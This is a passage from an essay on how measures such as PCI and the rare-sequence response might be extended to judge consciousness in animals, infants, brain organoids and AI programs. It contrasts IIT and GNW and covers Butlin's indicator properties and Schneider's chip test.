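PCI requires no task or instructions, so it seems easier to extend to other species. Negro and Mudrik think it might apply to other primates and mammals. In small animals, researchers can replace the magnetic coil with an electrode that delivers a brief current. The resulting value would not be directly comparable with a human one, because it depends on the number and position of the electrodes and on how the current spreads. Researchers could still test whether a rat's PCI is lower under anaesthesia than when the same rat is awake.

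This comparison isn't possible with isolated tissue. Researchers can keep a slice of cortex alive in a dish, or grow an organoid (a small three-dimensional culture of brain cells) from stem cells, and then stimulate it. Suppose a drug changes the tissue's response from complex to simple. We would already have thought that the drug removed consciousness in a rat, but there is no agreement that the tissue was conscious in the first place, so we would learn only that the drug makes its response simpler.

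The earlier figures for patients show how much this matters. Suppose someone guesses that an organoid has a 1 per cent chance of being conscious, then finds that it has a high PCI. If 94.7 per cent of conscious systems and 2 per cent of unconscious ones have a high PCI, the chance rises to about 32 per cent. If 21 per cent of unconscious systems have one, the chance rises to only about 4 per cent. Both false-pass rates come from data on people, and the rate for organoids could be higher.

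IIT doesn't require a body, behaviour or any outside input, so tissue with the right cause-effect structure would be conscious even though nothing it did could reveal this. According to GNW, by contrast, tissue without specialised systems, such as those for memory and movement, has nothing to broadcast information to, however complex its responses are. A high PCI value would therefore worry someone who accepts IIT much more than someone who accepts GNW.

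A high PCI value also wouldn't show that the tissue could suffer. PCI doesn't indicate whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant, and the tissue can't report any experiences. This matters because, on a popular view that Bayne and colleagues describe, only beings that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences have moral status.

### Extending the tests in steps

Under the iterative natural kind strategy, researchers first apply tests to people who can report their experiences, then to neighbouring populations, and only after that to more distant ones. Bayne and colleagues suggest that unresponsive patients, infants and our close animal relatives might count as neighbours, while organoids and AI systems are further away.

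It is unclear how to measure how close another system is to us. A newborn is closer to us than an adult octopus is in anatomy and ancestry, but an octopus may be closer in what it can do. Someone who accepts GNW should care most about whether a brain has the right kind of network, while someone who accepts IIT should care about its cause-effect structure. Bayne and colleagues hope that research into consciousness will settle which similarities matter. Until it does, researchers have to choose which ones to use, partly on theoretical grounds, before they can begin.

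The tests may also disagree. Bayne and colleagues give the example of an infant who responds to rare sequences but fails a test of neural complexity. They advise first asking whether the test is suitable for that kind of system. If her neural complexity is low because her cortex is immature, and nobody knows how complex a conscious infant's responses should be, we learn little from the failure. But we should be equally cautious about the pass, since nobody knows how often an unconscious infant would respond to a rare sequence.

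Going step by step doesn't remove this problem, but it makes mistakes easier to notice. A researcher who went straight from adults to organoids would have nothing to compare a surprising result with. If she studied monkeys and infants first, she might find that some features of the adult response, such as its exact timing, vary a lot between brains we think are conscious. She would then know not to rely on those features.

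### Programs and the machines that run them

Neither test in its current form applies to a computer program, because a program has no scalp on which to measure a P3b and no cortex for a magnetic pulse to activate. Researchers can build analogues of the tests, but these are easy to pass. *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* (2025) describes an artificial neural network that was given the same two kinds of five-tone sequence. The researchers measured how poorly the network predicted each tone and found that it detected rare sequences, even those in which all five tones were the same.

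Either this network is conscious or a system can detect such sequences without consciousness. Most people will choose the second. A defender of the human test can reply that human brains do the task differently, and that in adults the response disappears when they stop paying attention. This is a good reply, but it means that detecting the pattern is evidence of consciousness only in systems that detect it as we do.

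A version of PCI for artificial neural networks has a similar weakness. The test would change the activity of a few neurons and measure how hard the effects are to compress. Like the layered logic gates, a large network without feedback could score highly even though IIT implies that it isn't conscious.

Other researchers start from theories and work out what a program would need to be conscious. Negro and Mudrik describe a list of indicator properties that Patrick Butlin and colleagues published in 2023. The more of these properties a system has, the more likely it is to be conscious. The list avoids depending on a single theory, but it draws only on theories that explain consciousness by the computations a system carries out, which excludes IIT. It therefore can't help someone who doubts that the right computations are enough for consciousness.

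This doubt can reverse our conclusion about a single program. A program could have specialised modules that compete for a small shared store, with whatever wins becoming available to all of them. If GNW is a theory about how information flows, this program has at least the beginnings of a workspace on any computer that can run it. Under IIT, we have to examine the physical machine instead. Tononi and Koch hold that a conventional computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain, because its circuits lack the brain's cause-effect structure. If engineers built the same connections into the hardware, with physical feedback between the parts, the conclusion under IIT could change even though the program's outputs stayed the same.

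| System | GNW, as a theory of information flow | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace program on a conventional computer | Could be conscious | Next to no experience |
| The same workspace built into hardware with feedback | Could be conscious | Could be conscious |
| Isolated cortical tissue with a complex response | Probably not conscious | Could be conscious |

Negro and Mudrik also describe a hypothetical chip test, which the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed in 2019. Surgeons would replace part of a person's brain, such as an area that processes colour, with a silicon chip that does the same job. She would then check by introspection whether she still experienced colour. But if the chip did the same job, it would send the same signals to the rest of her brain, so we should expect her to say that she still experienced colour. Someone who accepts IIT could predict the same answer and still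 deny that the chip contributed to her experience.
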